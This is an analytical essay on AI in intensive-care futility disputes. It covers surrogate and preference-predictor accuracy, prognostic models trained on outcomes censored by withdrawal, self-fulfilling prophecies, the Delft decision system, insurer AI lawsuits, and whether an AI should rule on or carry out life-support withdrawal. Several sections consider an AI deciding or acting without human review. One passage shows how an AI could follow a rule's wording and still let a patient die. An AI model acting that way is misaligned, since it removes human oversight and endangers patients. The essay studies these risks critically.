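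Doctors often withdraw treatment early. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that doctors withdrew treatment from 32,385 of 155,639 patients with brain injuries in American trauma records, half of them within about 46 hours. Some of these 32,385 patients probably had unsurvivable injuries or had refused treatment in advance. But researchers who trained a machine-learning model on the records found that one of the best predictors of withdrawal was how often the hospital withdrew treatment from other patients. If two hospitals would treat the same patient differently, at least one of them is relying on something other than the patient's prognosis.

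### What would the patient have wanted?

Researchers can test surrogates only while the patient can still answer. They describe an illness, ask the patient what treatment he or she would want, and ask the surrogate to guess the answer. In the research that Prince and colleagues cite, surrogates were right in half to two-thirds of cases. Prince and colleagues also write that surrogates do no better than chance, but random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so that claim fits only the bottom of the range.

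The patient's own earlier answer is also an imperfect standard. A review that Prince and colleagues cite found that about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed stable over time. When preferences changed, a surrogate who remembered exactly what the patient once said could still be wrong about the patient's present wishes. Some apparent mistakes by surrogates may be correct guesses about how the patient's preferences would have changed.

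A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. The original version bases its estimate on the preferences of people who are similar in characteristics such as age and sex. It could be accurate on average and still be of little use in a futility dispute, because the families who object are not a random sample of families.

Suppose that 940 of 1,000 patients would refuse a ventilator if permanently unconscious and 60 would want one. Predicting refusal for every patient would be right 94% of the time. Now suppose that when doctors propose to stop ventilation, the families of all 60 patients who would want it object, along with 60 other families who have misjudged their relative's wishes. In those 120 disputes, the same prediction would be right only half the time, because it would be wrong about all 60 patients who would want the ventilator.

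The philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, which would try to avoid this by learning from the patient's own words and choices. It might draw on emails, social media posts, recorded conversations, past medical decisions and survey answers. It could also estimate how much weight the patient would have given to the family's opinion.

Prince, Earp and colleagues describe the personalised version as hypothetical. They say that existing programs can predict preferences from demographic data, but research has yet to show whether AI predicts a patient's wishes as well as a surrogate does. Their suggestion that AI may prove more reliable overall is a reasonable hope but unproven. A good test would compare the program's predictions with relatives' predictions for the same patients, and report results separately for those who wanted more treatment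 than most people do.

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that more personal data would solve the problem. Most people have left little evidence about the relevant medical choices, and those who have may be wrong about how they would feel. Someone might post for years that death would be better than a spinal cord injury, although many people with such an injury find life better than they expected. A program that learned from those posts would repeat the mistake. Evidence from the Geneva survivors suggests that this worry is serious, though it applies equally to a daughter who remembers her father saying the same thing.

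Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues also describe Ms P, who has been on a ventilator for nearly a week and whose kidneys are beginning to fail. Her family doubts that dialysis would help her, but a program recommends it because of cheerful posts she wrote three years ago. Her children saw her decline after that, and they know she liked to seem happy to her friends. Here the family has better evidence than the program. Doctors can ask a surrogate where a belief about the patient comes from, but to examine a program's prediction in the same way, they would need to see which of the patient's words it was based on.

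### What prognostic models learn from patients who died

A prognostic model uses the records of earlier patients to estimate a patient's chance of an outcome, such as recovery. Researchers measure the model's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients, usually with the AUC. This is the probability that the model assigns a higher chance of recovery to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers also check calibration, which is how closely the predicted chances match actual rates. For example, about 10% of the patients assigned a 10% chance of recovery should recover. External validation tests the model at hospitals whose data were not used to build it.

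Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients at one American hospital whose hearts had stopped and restarted. They counted patients as recovered if they regained the ability to follow spoken commands and left hospital alive. For 1,650 patients, or 61.7%, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support.

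Anyone who trains a model on these records must decide how to handle the 1,650 patients. Researchers can leave them out, assume they would all have died, or give each one the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment continued. They can also ask specialists to estimate each patient's chances. Schoeffer and colleagues had three such estimates for each of 1,428 patients, from an international panel of 38 experts. The researchers built ten models, each handling the missing outcomes differently.

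The ten models did almost equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. But they disagreed sharply about the patients whose treatment had stopped. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold for withdrawal, and the share of these patients at or below it depended on the method:

| How the model handled withdrawn patients | Share given a chance of 1% or less |
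|---|---|
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Left them out | 30.1% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 23.4% |
| Used all three experts' estimates | 6.7% |
| Used the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, at least one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another estimated it at more than 10%. One patient's chance was more than 70% under one model and less than 5% under another. For a different patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

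Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers converted the experts' answers. They counted an answer of 1% to 5% as 5%, which made the models that used experts more optimistic. This conversion does not explain the gap between 52.0% and 30.1%, since neither of those models used the experts.

The AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the models are for the patients who matter most in a decision to withdraw treatment. Nobody can check the models' calibration for these patients, because nobody knows how they would have fared if treatment had continued. Schoeffer and colleagues tested the models on held-out patients from the same hospital, so the results also don't show how well any of them would work elsewhere. External validation would help with that, but another hospital's records would lack the same outcomes if its doctors also withdrew treatment.

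### Do models predict better than doctors?

The evidence on doctors' predictions is mixed. Neville and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted death about as accurately as the scoring systems of the time. *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* reports an informal test in which 17 doctors estimated the chance of survival in four written cardiac arrest scenarios. Their estimates differed from the observed and modelled rates by up to a factor of three. This suggests that doctors need help estimating survival, but the test was small and the doctors could not examine any patients.

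A larger comparison, *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay*, tested 65 doctors against commercial-style prediction software on how long patients would remain in intensive care. The correlation with the actual stay was 0.34 for the doctors and 0.36 for the software, so each accounted for only about an eighth of the variation between patients. Predicting length of stay is different from predicting survival, and a model could be much better at one than the other. But a family might reasonably ask how doctors who predict length of stay this poorly can be sure about a patient's next six months.

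A more accurate model might not change families' decisions. May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, told Kusterbeck that intensive care scores already put some patients' risk of death at 80% or 90%, and that this does not really change whether families want to stop treatment.

### The Delft system predicts what doctors would choose

Some software for these decisions predicts what doctors would choose, not what will happen to the patient. Councyl, a company in Delft in the Netherlands, worked with two Amsterdam hospitals on a system that estimates what share of intensive care doctors would continue treatment, try it for another week, or withdraw it. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's development.

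The researchers first asked specialists which facts they considered when deciding, and settled on twelve, including age, frailty, suffering, the expected damage to various organs, and whether the patient or family would accept future disability. Thirty-six doctors, ten of them still in training, then each decided what to do in 25 made-up cases. The researchers used these 900 decisions to calculate a weight for each fact.

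The system adds up the weights that apply to a patient to give one score for continuing (*C*) and another for a one-week trial (*T*). Withdrawal always has a score of zero. The predicted share of doctors who would withdraw is then

1 / (1 + e^*C* + e^*T*),

and the shares for the other two choices have e^*C* or e^*T* on top instead of 1.

One example is a 70-year-old who is not improving, is slightly frail, was expected to live more than five years before this illness, and is not suffering severely. The patient will probably have mild heart problems, moderate lung damage and some neurological disability, and might find this acceptable. The published weights give scores of about 1.85 for continuing and 1.38 for a trial. The table shows the result and what happens when one fact changes.

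| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, disability possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Same, but aged 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 70, disability probably unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The first and last patients have the same prognosis, yet the share of doctors who would withdraw life support rises from 9% to 55%. The increase is sensible if the system is meant to describe doctors' decisions, because doctors should take a patient's values into account. Reading the 55% as the chance that treatment will fail would be a serious mistake.

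The system also depends on a doctor's predictions, because the doctor must first enter the expected damage to the patient's heart, lungs, kidneys and brain. If these predictions are too pessimistic, the system will report that more colleagues would withdraw life support, and the doctor may take this as independent confirmation.

The system's fit to the doctors' choices was moderate. The reported fit implies that it typically gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45%, compared with one in three for a random guess among the three options. Doctors in the two hospitals did not differ significantly, but trainees gave frailty more weight than senior doctors did. About half of the 75 doctors invited took part. The cases did not name a disease, and doctors decided each one only once, whereas in intensive care they reassess their patients repeatedly.

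The system's most important weakness for futility disputes is that it treats "patient or family values" as a single fact, so it cannot distinguish a patient who wanted treatment from a family that wants it against the patient's wishes. Thoral and colleagues also warn that the system could reinforce the majority's opinion, and recommend testing it with the public and patients' groups. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for Councyl. The study followed no real patients, so it provides no evidence that using the system improves decisions.

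### A hypothetical model that seems never to be wrong

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 intensive care patients, 200 would survive with full treatment and 800 would die whatever doctors did. A prognostic model predicts that treatment will fail for 480 of the 800 who would die and 2 of the 200 who would survive.

Only 2 of the 482 flags (0.4%) are wrong, but those 2 patients are 1% of the 200 who could have lived. A doctor deciding about one flagged patient needs to know that such patients have a 0.4% chance of survival. A hospital deciding whether to act on every flag should also know that one in every hundred potential survivors would die as a result.

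Now suppose that doctors stop treatment for all 482. Everyone who was flagged dies, including the 2 who would have lived.

| | If everyone receives full treatment | If doctors stop treatment for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 480 of 482 | 482 of 482 |
| Survivors in the hospital's records | 200 | 198 |
| Flags that the records show to be wrong | 2 (0.4%) | 0 |
| Survivors whom the model had flagged | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0 of 198 |

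If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will find no mistakes to correct, and that would be true even if the model were much worse. If the model had flagged 50 of the 200 potential survivors, all 50 would have died after treatment stopped, and every flag would again have looked correct. The 482 deaths would also satisfy the rule that a treatment is futile if it has failed in the last 100 cases, although none of these patients received full treatment.

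van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove mathematically that this can happen. They describe a class of models whose use harms some patients without reducing the models' discrimination. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not notice the harm.

Retraining can also increase the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts the chance of survival at 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. Without it, these patients die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO later improves enough to save many such patients, the hospital won't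 find out.

Stroke care shows signs of this process. Doctors use a simple score to grade bleeding in the brain, though its creators have discouraged them from using it to decide a patient's prognosis. Kusterbeck describes a study of 12,426 stroke patients in which doctors withdrew treatment more often, including early on, from patients with higher scores. The score may not have caused the withdrawals, since these patients were also more seriously ill. Whatever the cause, each withdrawal from a high-scoring patient adds a death to the record for high scores.

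Conversely, if a model predicts that a patient is about to go into shock and doctors prevent the shock, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that help patients most may therefore seem the least accurate.

### How could anyone find the hidden mistakes?

The simplest remedy is to wait, which gives patients who are going to improve more time to do so before doctors decide. American stroke guidelines advise against withdrawing treatment in the first 48 hours after bleeding in the brain. Waiting helps less when a patient's recovery would take months, and it can't show what would have happened to patients whose treatment has already stopped.

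Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. In the hypothetical hospital, this would mean learning mainly from patients whose treatment continued, which works only if there are enough of them. In the cardiac arrest records that Schoeffer and colleagues used, some patients had such clear signs of a poor prognosis that doctors almost never continued treatment, so there were very few continued-treatment cases to learn from.

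A related method, prediction under intervention, estimates what would happen to the same patient under different treatments. For example, a model might give one chance of survival if the ventilator continues for two weeks and another if the patient receives only comfort care. A model trained on ordinary hospital records has to adjust for every important difference between patients whose treatment continued and those whose treatment stopped. The records often lack some of this information, such as what the family told the doctors about the patient.

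Randomised trials avoid that problem. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning some hospitals or units to use a model and others to work without it, then comparing how their patients do. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

These trials are also much better at detecting frequent mistakes than rare ones. Suppose one group of hospitals gives everyone full treatment, so that 20% survive, and the other stops treatment for every patient the model flags. If the model wrongly flags 50 potential survivors in every 1,000 patients, survival falls to 15%, and a trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000, survival falls only to 19.8%, and the trial would need about 625,000 patients in each group for the same chance, before allowing for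 similarities between patients in the same hospital. To detect mistakes that rare, researchers would have to follow flagged patients whose treatment continued.

These cases sometimes arise because a family refuses to accept a prognosis. Tinslee Lewis's doctors learned that their forecast was wrong only because a court made them continue treatment. This is not a reason to keep treating a patient who is suffering, and patients in disputes may differ from others with the same diagnosis. But a hospital that already continues treatment at a family's request should record what the doctors or the model predicted and follow the patient long enough to check.

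Hospitals should also keep testing a model after they start using it. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, recommends that developers report calibration among the patients with whom doctors will use the tool, and express uncertainty as a range or as best, worst and most likely cases. These reports would discourage false precision, but they would not reveal the 2 missing survivors. If treatment stops for the patients a model predicts will die, they die and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

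Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers instead predict something useful to doctors that does not depend on unknowable outcomes. One possibility is to predict doctors' own decisions, because hospital records show whether treatment stopped even when they cannot show whether the patient would have lived had it continued. Ayham Alkhachroum, a neurologist who worked on the model of withdrawal after brain injury, told Kusterbeck that nobody should use it to make decisions about individual patients. He recommends using it to look for patterns, such as a hospital giving too much weight to age or withdrawing treatment unusually early.

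## May an AI judge care futile and end it over a family's objection?

AI could play four roles in a futility dispute. If Mr Mugler's children refused to let his doctors remove the breathing tube, a program could estimate his chance of recovery, recommend that treatment stop, rule against the children, or switch off the ventilator itself. Doctors, the family, a committee and a court can all catch a mistake in an estimate or a recommendation, but far fewer people can do so once a program rules on the dispute or acts on the ruling.

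| Role | Position in 2026 | Who could still catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating prognosis | Hospitals use intensive care scores, and researchers have built newer machine-learning models | Doctors, family, committee, court |
| Recommending | Researchers have built the Delft system, which shows how many doctors would withdraw treatment; personalised preference predictors are still hypothetical | Doctors, family, committee, court |
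| Ruling on the dispute | Proposed, as a first step before a committee or court | Whoever hears an appeal |
| Carrying out the withdrawal | Hypothetical | Only someone watching at the bedside |

Thoral and colleagues note that researchers had already applied the Delft system's method to decisions about admitting COVID-19 patients to intensive care and operating on newborns with a dangerous bowel disease.

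The person who carries out a withdrawal of life support is a safeguard even after the decision is made, because they can still question it. Michael Hickson's family says that when his condition improved, staff questioned the plan to let him die. Their questions did not save him, but a program that only followed the order would not have raised them.

### How AI might serve each definition of futility

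Hospitals already make decisions about futility under one definition or another, so Prince and colleagues ask whether AI could improve those decisions under each definition, without choosing one.

If futility depends on the patient's goals, Prince and colleagues suggest an online tool that compares the family's expectations with the medical record and the prognosis. It would list where the family and doctors agree and differ, and point out factual errors, including claims by doctors that are more certain than the evidence allows. The tool might show that Mr Mugler's children accept the prognosis and want him kept alive anyway. His doctors could then stop explaining the prognosis to them. If nobody knows what he wanted, a preference predictor could estimate it. Prince and colleagues would weigh that estimate alongside his interests, particularly if it suggests he would refuse life support,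 because acting on a wrong estimate would then end his life.

If futility means a very low chance of success, a better model would help a hospital apply a threshold it has already chosen. Prince and colleagues cite models that predict whether a defibrillator will restart a heart and whether a ventilated patient will die within 30 days, 90 days or a year. They accept that no such model can determine how small a chance is worth taking.

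For rationing, they know of no AI model that estimates both the cost of a patient's treatment and its effect. One method they suggest is to rank patients by cost and again by chance of success, then multiply the two ranks. This can go badly wrong, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. In this invented example, a lower product means a higher priority:

| Patient | Cost | Chance of success | Cost rank × chance rank | Cost per expected success |
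|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | 1% | 1 × 3 = 3 | £2,000,000 |
| B | £21,000 | 60% | 2 × 2 = 4 | £35,000 |
| C | £200,000 | 61% | 3 × 1 = 3 | about £328,000 |

Patient B is by far the best value but ranks last. A patient's rank could also change overnight because someone else arrived in the unit. The other suggestion, cost per quality-adjusted life year, avoids both problems. But a quality-adjusted life year counts for less if the person's health is poor, so a disabled patient gets less credit for the same extra year. A Texas committee that relied on this measure would also be judging quality of life, which the law forbids.

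Prince and colleagues look to software from other kinds of dispute to help hospitals that rely on a fair procedure. Family Winner, a program for divorcing couples, divides items according to how much each spouse says they value them. That works because one person can have the house and the other the savings, whereas a ventilator is either on or off. The program might help the two sides agree on how long a trial of treatment should last, but not on whether to end treatment. Another program, ReConsider, helps people restructure their arguments until they agree or accept that they can't, and draws conclusions about the dispute much as a judge would.

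One ambitious proposal is a model that would compare a dispute with a survey of local people's values to determine whether the family's position is reasonable. The comparison could show a family that many people share its view, but it could not show that an unusual view is wrong.

### The risks, and why people keep the final decision

Most of the data used to train medical AI are in English and come from American hospitals, so Prince and colleagues want hospitals elsewhere to train models on local data and test them locally. They require an AI to be at least as accurate as the people it would assist. They also worry about models that learn from deaths their own predictions helped to cause, and about doctors who defer to a program instead of using their own judgment. An AI that disagrees with the doctor could also add a third side to the dispute.

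Leaving race out of a model may do little to remove bias if other facts in the record reveal the patient's race. Prince and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model generally cannot be fair by every reasonable measure at once when outcomes differ between groups.

Suppose a model sorts patients into those with a 5% chance of recovery and those with a 50% chance, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 patients. The first group has 200 low-chance patients and 800 high-chance ones, so 410 would recover with treatment, including 10 low-chance patients. The second has 600 low-chance patients and 400 high-chance ones, so 230 would recover, including 30 low-chance patients. If doctors stop treating all low-chance patients, 2.4% of the patients who would have recovered in the first group die, compared with 13% in the second.

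Some AI systems also cannot explain their predictions. Prince and colleagues reply that doctors often cannot fully explain theirs either, and that greater accuracy may be worth some loss of transparency. This is a fair defence of a prognostic model, whose accuracy researchers can at least partly measure. It does not extend to a program that rules on disputes, because no later event shows whether a life was worth prolonging.

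They conclude that AI could help prevent or resolve disputes if people regulate and test it, but that "doctors or courts must retain the final responsibility". They say much more about how AI could help than about why a person must decide. They also suggest that a program might serve as a first step before a committee, tribunal or court. In practice, the program's answer would then be final for a family without the money or strength to appeal.

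### Who must decide under Texas and English law

Texas law assigns each step to people. Only the attending physician can start the section 166.046 procedure, and a program cannot be an attending physician. A committee must then hear the family, deliberate, and explain its decision in writing. These steps don't prevent the doctor or the committee from consulting a model. But the committee must consider five listed matters and the patient's well-being. If its members merely adopted a model's output, a family could argue that they had not followed the procedure, and the hospital's immunity depends on following it.

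In England, the High Court hears disputes over children. Under the *Townsend* ruling, which is now before the Supreme Court, disputes over incapacitated adults go to the Court of Protection. A model's estimate could be used as evidence, as Alfie Evans's brain scans were, and the family's lawyers could question an expert about it. A hospital could not avoid the hearing by calling the estimate a clinical decision. French and Ontario law also leave the decision to people.

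### What the insurance lawsuits may show about human oversight

Requiring a person to decide accomplishes little if that person is not free to disagree with the program. Three American lawsuits about health insurance raise this problem, though none concerns withdrawing a ventilator.

Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families say the company used a program called nH Predict to end coverage. The program estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

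Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the program nominally estimated how long patients would need care but came close to determining when their care would end.

UnitedHealth says the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations. No court has decided who is right. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that question for later but required the company to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's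 AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. Another widely repeated figure comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suspicious, but the company may have changed other practices at the same time.

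The surviving claims are also narrower than the publicity suggests. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs are suing it for breaking that promise. If they win, that would not establish a general right to a human decision, and another insurer might avoid the claim by promising less. UnitedHealth gave evidence that naviHealth does not use the program for long-term acute care hospitals, which might take a patient like Mr Mugler.

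Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a whole class of patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change because, according to a *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, she let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines. The amendment concerns the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has reviewed. The plaintiffs had argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company raised the doctrine too late.

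Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In August 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky let claims including fraud and breach of contract proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025). In July 2026, the court noted in an *Order* (2026) that the plaintiffs wanted more time to seek class certification.

The suit against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of using it to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful review. Potter puts the alleged rate at about one a second. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court has dismissed some of the plaintiffs' legal claims. A *Minute Order* (2026) set 15 October 2026 as the deadline to seek class certification, but in an August *Joint Stipulation* (2026) both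 sides asked to extend the schedule.

If the allegations against Cigna are true, doctors approved every refusal but exercised almost no judgment. A law that requires a doctor's signature before life support ends could fail in the same way.

### The case for giving an AI authority

The alternative to an AI judge is often something much worse than an ideal court. The committee that voted to end Tinslee Lewis's treatment, for example, consisted mostly of hospital staff and had no written standard. An advocate of AI authority could argue:

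1. An AI can predict a patient's outcome more accurately than doctors or committee members.
2. It would treat similar patients alike.
3. It has no job to protect and no colleagues to please.
4. It can decide in minutes, before the patient dies or spends more weeks in pain.
5. Whoever decides most accurately, consistently, independently and quickly should have the authority to decide.

The first premise may become true for some illnesses, but nobody can yet show it for patients whose treatment doctors stopped. A more powerful AI would not solve this by itself, because nobody can tell from the records which of those patients would have recovered.

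The second is true if every hospital uses the same program, but much less true if hospitals buy different ones. The cardiac arrest models that Schoeffer and colleagues built had almost the same measured accuracy, but disagreed sharply about the patients whose treatment had stopped. Similar patients could therefore live or die depending on which software their hospital chose. A published standard would also make committees more consistent.

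The program's independence depends on who owns and adjusts it. In an opinion article for Fox News, two neurosurgeons ask whether families could trust an AI surrogate funded by a hospital system or an insurer. They point out that an insurer could bias it towards withdrawal to save money, and a hospital could bias it towards expensive treatment to earn more. A public body could run the program instead, but then the independence would come from that body, which could just as well appoint independent people.

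Speed is the best of the four advantages. Robert Barnor died on the morning of his hearing, and other patients have died before a court could rule. But a quick decision to continue treatment is much safer than a quick decision to stop it, because waiting sometimes shows that the prognosis was wrong. Ontario's tribunal must begin a hearing within seven days, so human decisions need not take months.

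Even if the first four premises were true, the fifth would not follow. The most accurate forecaster has a good claim to be believed about the forecast, but skill at forecasting does not qualify it to decide that a mother's religious reasons for continuing treatment should give way.

### The case against

The first objection is that a prediction does not determine when treatment should stop. If Mr Mugler has a 2% chance of going home, his doctors may think this too low to justify treatment and his children may think it worth taking, even if both sides accept the figure. An advocate could reply that the public should choose the threshold and the AI should only apply it. This reply works well for a simple rule about survival, but less well for a judgment about best interests, where someone has to compare this patient's pain with the value of more time with the family.

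An AI could also make that comparison. Language models can produce moral arguments as readily as forecasts, and sometimes better ones than a tired committee would write. The objection to letting an AI decide then has to be about authority. A judge can override a family because a public process gave the judge that power and other courts can correct the result. Parliament or a state legislature could give an AI the same power, but it would need a reason to think the public could accept the AI's values, and a good argument in one case would not show this.

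Families are also owed reasons and a chance to appeal. A program could supply written reasons, but they might not describe how it reached its answer. An appeal to a court would protect families better, but the court would then have the final authority. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, a bioethicist interviewed in Harvard Medical School's *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?*, is reluctant to "give away our humanity in making decisions of high consequence". Many families would surely feel the same, and would want to speak to someone who knows what it is to lose a parent. But human sympathy is uneven. In Piscitello's survey, doctors gave more weight to some religious reasons than to others, and a program might treat families with different religious reasons more equally.

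Someone must also be accountable for mistakes. A legislature could solve part of this problem by making the hospital or the manufacturer pay. Prince and colleagues recommend legal protection for professionals who use AI tools, which might encourage doctors to try them. But combined with the immunity Texas already gives, that protection could leave a family with nobody to hold responsible unless the law also made the manufacturer liable.

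The last objection is that a single flaw in the AI could affect many patients. Suppose committees in many hospitals decide 1,000 disputes a year and wrongly end treatment in 4% of them, while a single AI does so in only 2%. The AI makes 20 fatal mistakes instead of 40, which is a strong argument for it. But all 20 might be patients with the same rare disease, whom the AI always misjudges. Committees with a 4% error rate would have decided correctly for about 19 of them. Because committees disagree, some patients with the disease would also survive, and doctors could learn from them that it was less hopeless than it seemed. If the AI ended treatment for every such patient, no one would survive to reveal the flaw. But a developer who found it could correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with hundreds of committees.

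### Which objections would a perfect machine answer?

Imagine a machine that always knows whether a patient would survive with treatment, in what condition, and with how much pain.

| Objection | Would it survive perfect prediction? | Does it apply to hospital committees? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction does not set the threshold | Yes | Yes, because medical expertise does not set it either |
| Families are owed reasons | Yes, for the value judgment | Less so in Texas since 2023, when written reasons became compulsory |
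| Families are owed an appeal | Yes, for the value judgment | Yes, where courts cannot reverse the committee |
| Someone must answer for error | Only for errors of value | Yes, where the law gives immunity |
| One flaw repeats across patients | Only if the flaw is in the threshold | Much less, because committees decide separately |

Such a machine would have settled most of the dispute over Charlie Gard, which was mainly about whether the therapy could help, but much less of the dispute over Alfie Evans, whose parents valued his life as it was. It would also have shown Barnor's family whether he was really squeezing his wife's hand, but not whether dialysis was worthwhile if he wasn't.

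A perfect AI judge would need little authority in disputes about facts, because most families would have good reason to believe it. Some families would still want treatment to continue even at a 0% chance of survival, as some relatives did in the survey that Kon and colleagues cite.

Most of these objections also count against giving hospital committees the final decision. Someone who rejects an AI judge because it offers no appeal should reject the Texas committee for the same reason.

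### Two simple rules for an AI

An AI that could act in intensive care would need limits. Two obvious candidates are "never end life support over an objection" and "never harm the patient".

| Case | Never end life support over an objection | Never harm the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie Gard | The ventilator continues, even if he is in pain | Continuing may hurt him and stopping kills him, so the rule may forbid both |
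| Tinslee Lewis | The ventilator continues, and she later goes home | The answer depends on a forecast that turned out to be wrong |
| Robert Barnor | The AI must not stop dialysis, but may not have to replace a blocked line | A new line risks infection and bleeding, so the rule may forbid the operation that keeps him alive |

The first rule is clear about a running ventilator but less clear about Barnor, whose dialysis ended when doctors declined to fit a new long-term line. An AI that followed the wording could let him die without "ending" anything. The rule would have to cover failing to renew treatment too, and specify how much new treatment the AI must arrange. It also needs to define whose objection counts, since Chris Dunn's divorced parents disagreed with each other and Hickson's wife was not his legal guardian.

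"Never harm the patient" is much less useful, though it sounds more humane, because it leaves open whether death is a harm. If death always counts, the AI can never stop treatment. If only pain counts, the AI could end the life of any patient whose treatment hurts. If both count and Charlie felt pain, the AI has no permitted choice in his case. "Do the least harm" would give an answer, but only after someone had compared pain with death. The AI would then be applying something close to the best interests test, with all its disputed judgments about the value of a life.

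The first rule would be bad for doctors and courts, because it would let a family prolong a patient's agony indefinitely. It would do much less harm if it applied only to an AI, because a court could still order an end to Charlie's treatment and doctors could still carry out the order.

### An AI that can delay a withdrawal but never authorise one

An AI might therefore be allowed to pause a withdrawal of life support but never to approve one. Before doctors withdrew support, it would check the record for signs of a mistake, such as a fair chance of recovery, a large disagreement between models, or evidence that the patient wanted treatment. If it found one, it would pause the withdrawal for a fixed time while an independent doctor reviewed the case. It could not block a withdrawal that the patient had validly requested.

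Suppose doctors propose 1,000 withdrawals, and 20 of the patients would recover if treatment continued. The program flags 15 of these 20, and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. If each flag pauses the withdrawal for three days, the false alarms add 294 days of treatment, some of it painful, while 15 people who would have died get a second look. Many hospitals would consider this worthwhile, provided they kept flagged patients comfortable and let a senior doctor shorten the pause for anyone whose pain they could not control.

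Five of the 887 unflagged patients would also have recovered, and doctors may take the absence of a warning as permission to withdraw life support. The program would then be authorising withdrawals in practice. To discourage this, it should never display a message that a case is clear, and independent doctors should review a random sample of unflagged cases as well.

A program could also trigger a review without predicting anything. In Barnor's case, software that searched the notes for unresolved objections could have alerted the trust's lawyers, or an outside body, well before his dialysis stopped. Prince and colleagues suggest that AI could also look for bias in decisions, for example by comparing how a hospital treats similar patients from different groups.

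This arrangement would not have helped everyone. A judge already reviewed Charlie Gard's case, and a model trained on children like Tinslee Lewis might have matched her doctors' judgment and flagged nothing. Her mother's objection, followed by a court order, kept her alive. An automatic check would most help patients who have nobody to object for them and those whose relatives gave in because they thought resistance was pointless.

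Somebody must also have the power to end the pause, and that person should not work for the treating team or whoever pays for the care. Otherwise the hospital could make the check meaningless by setting a target for how quickly staff dismiss its warnings.
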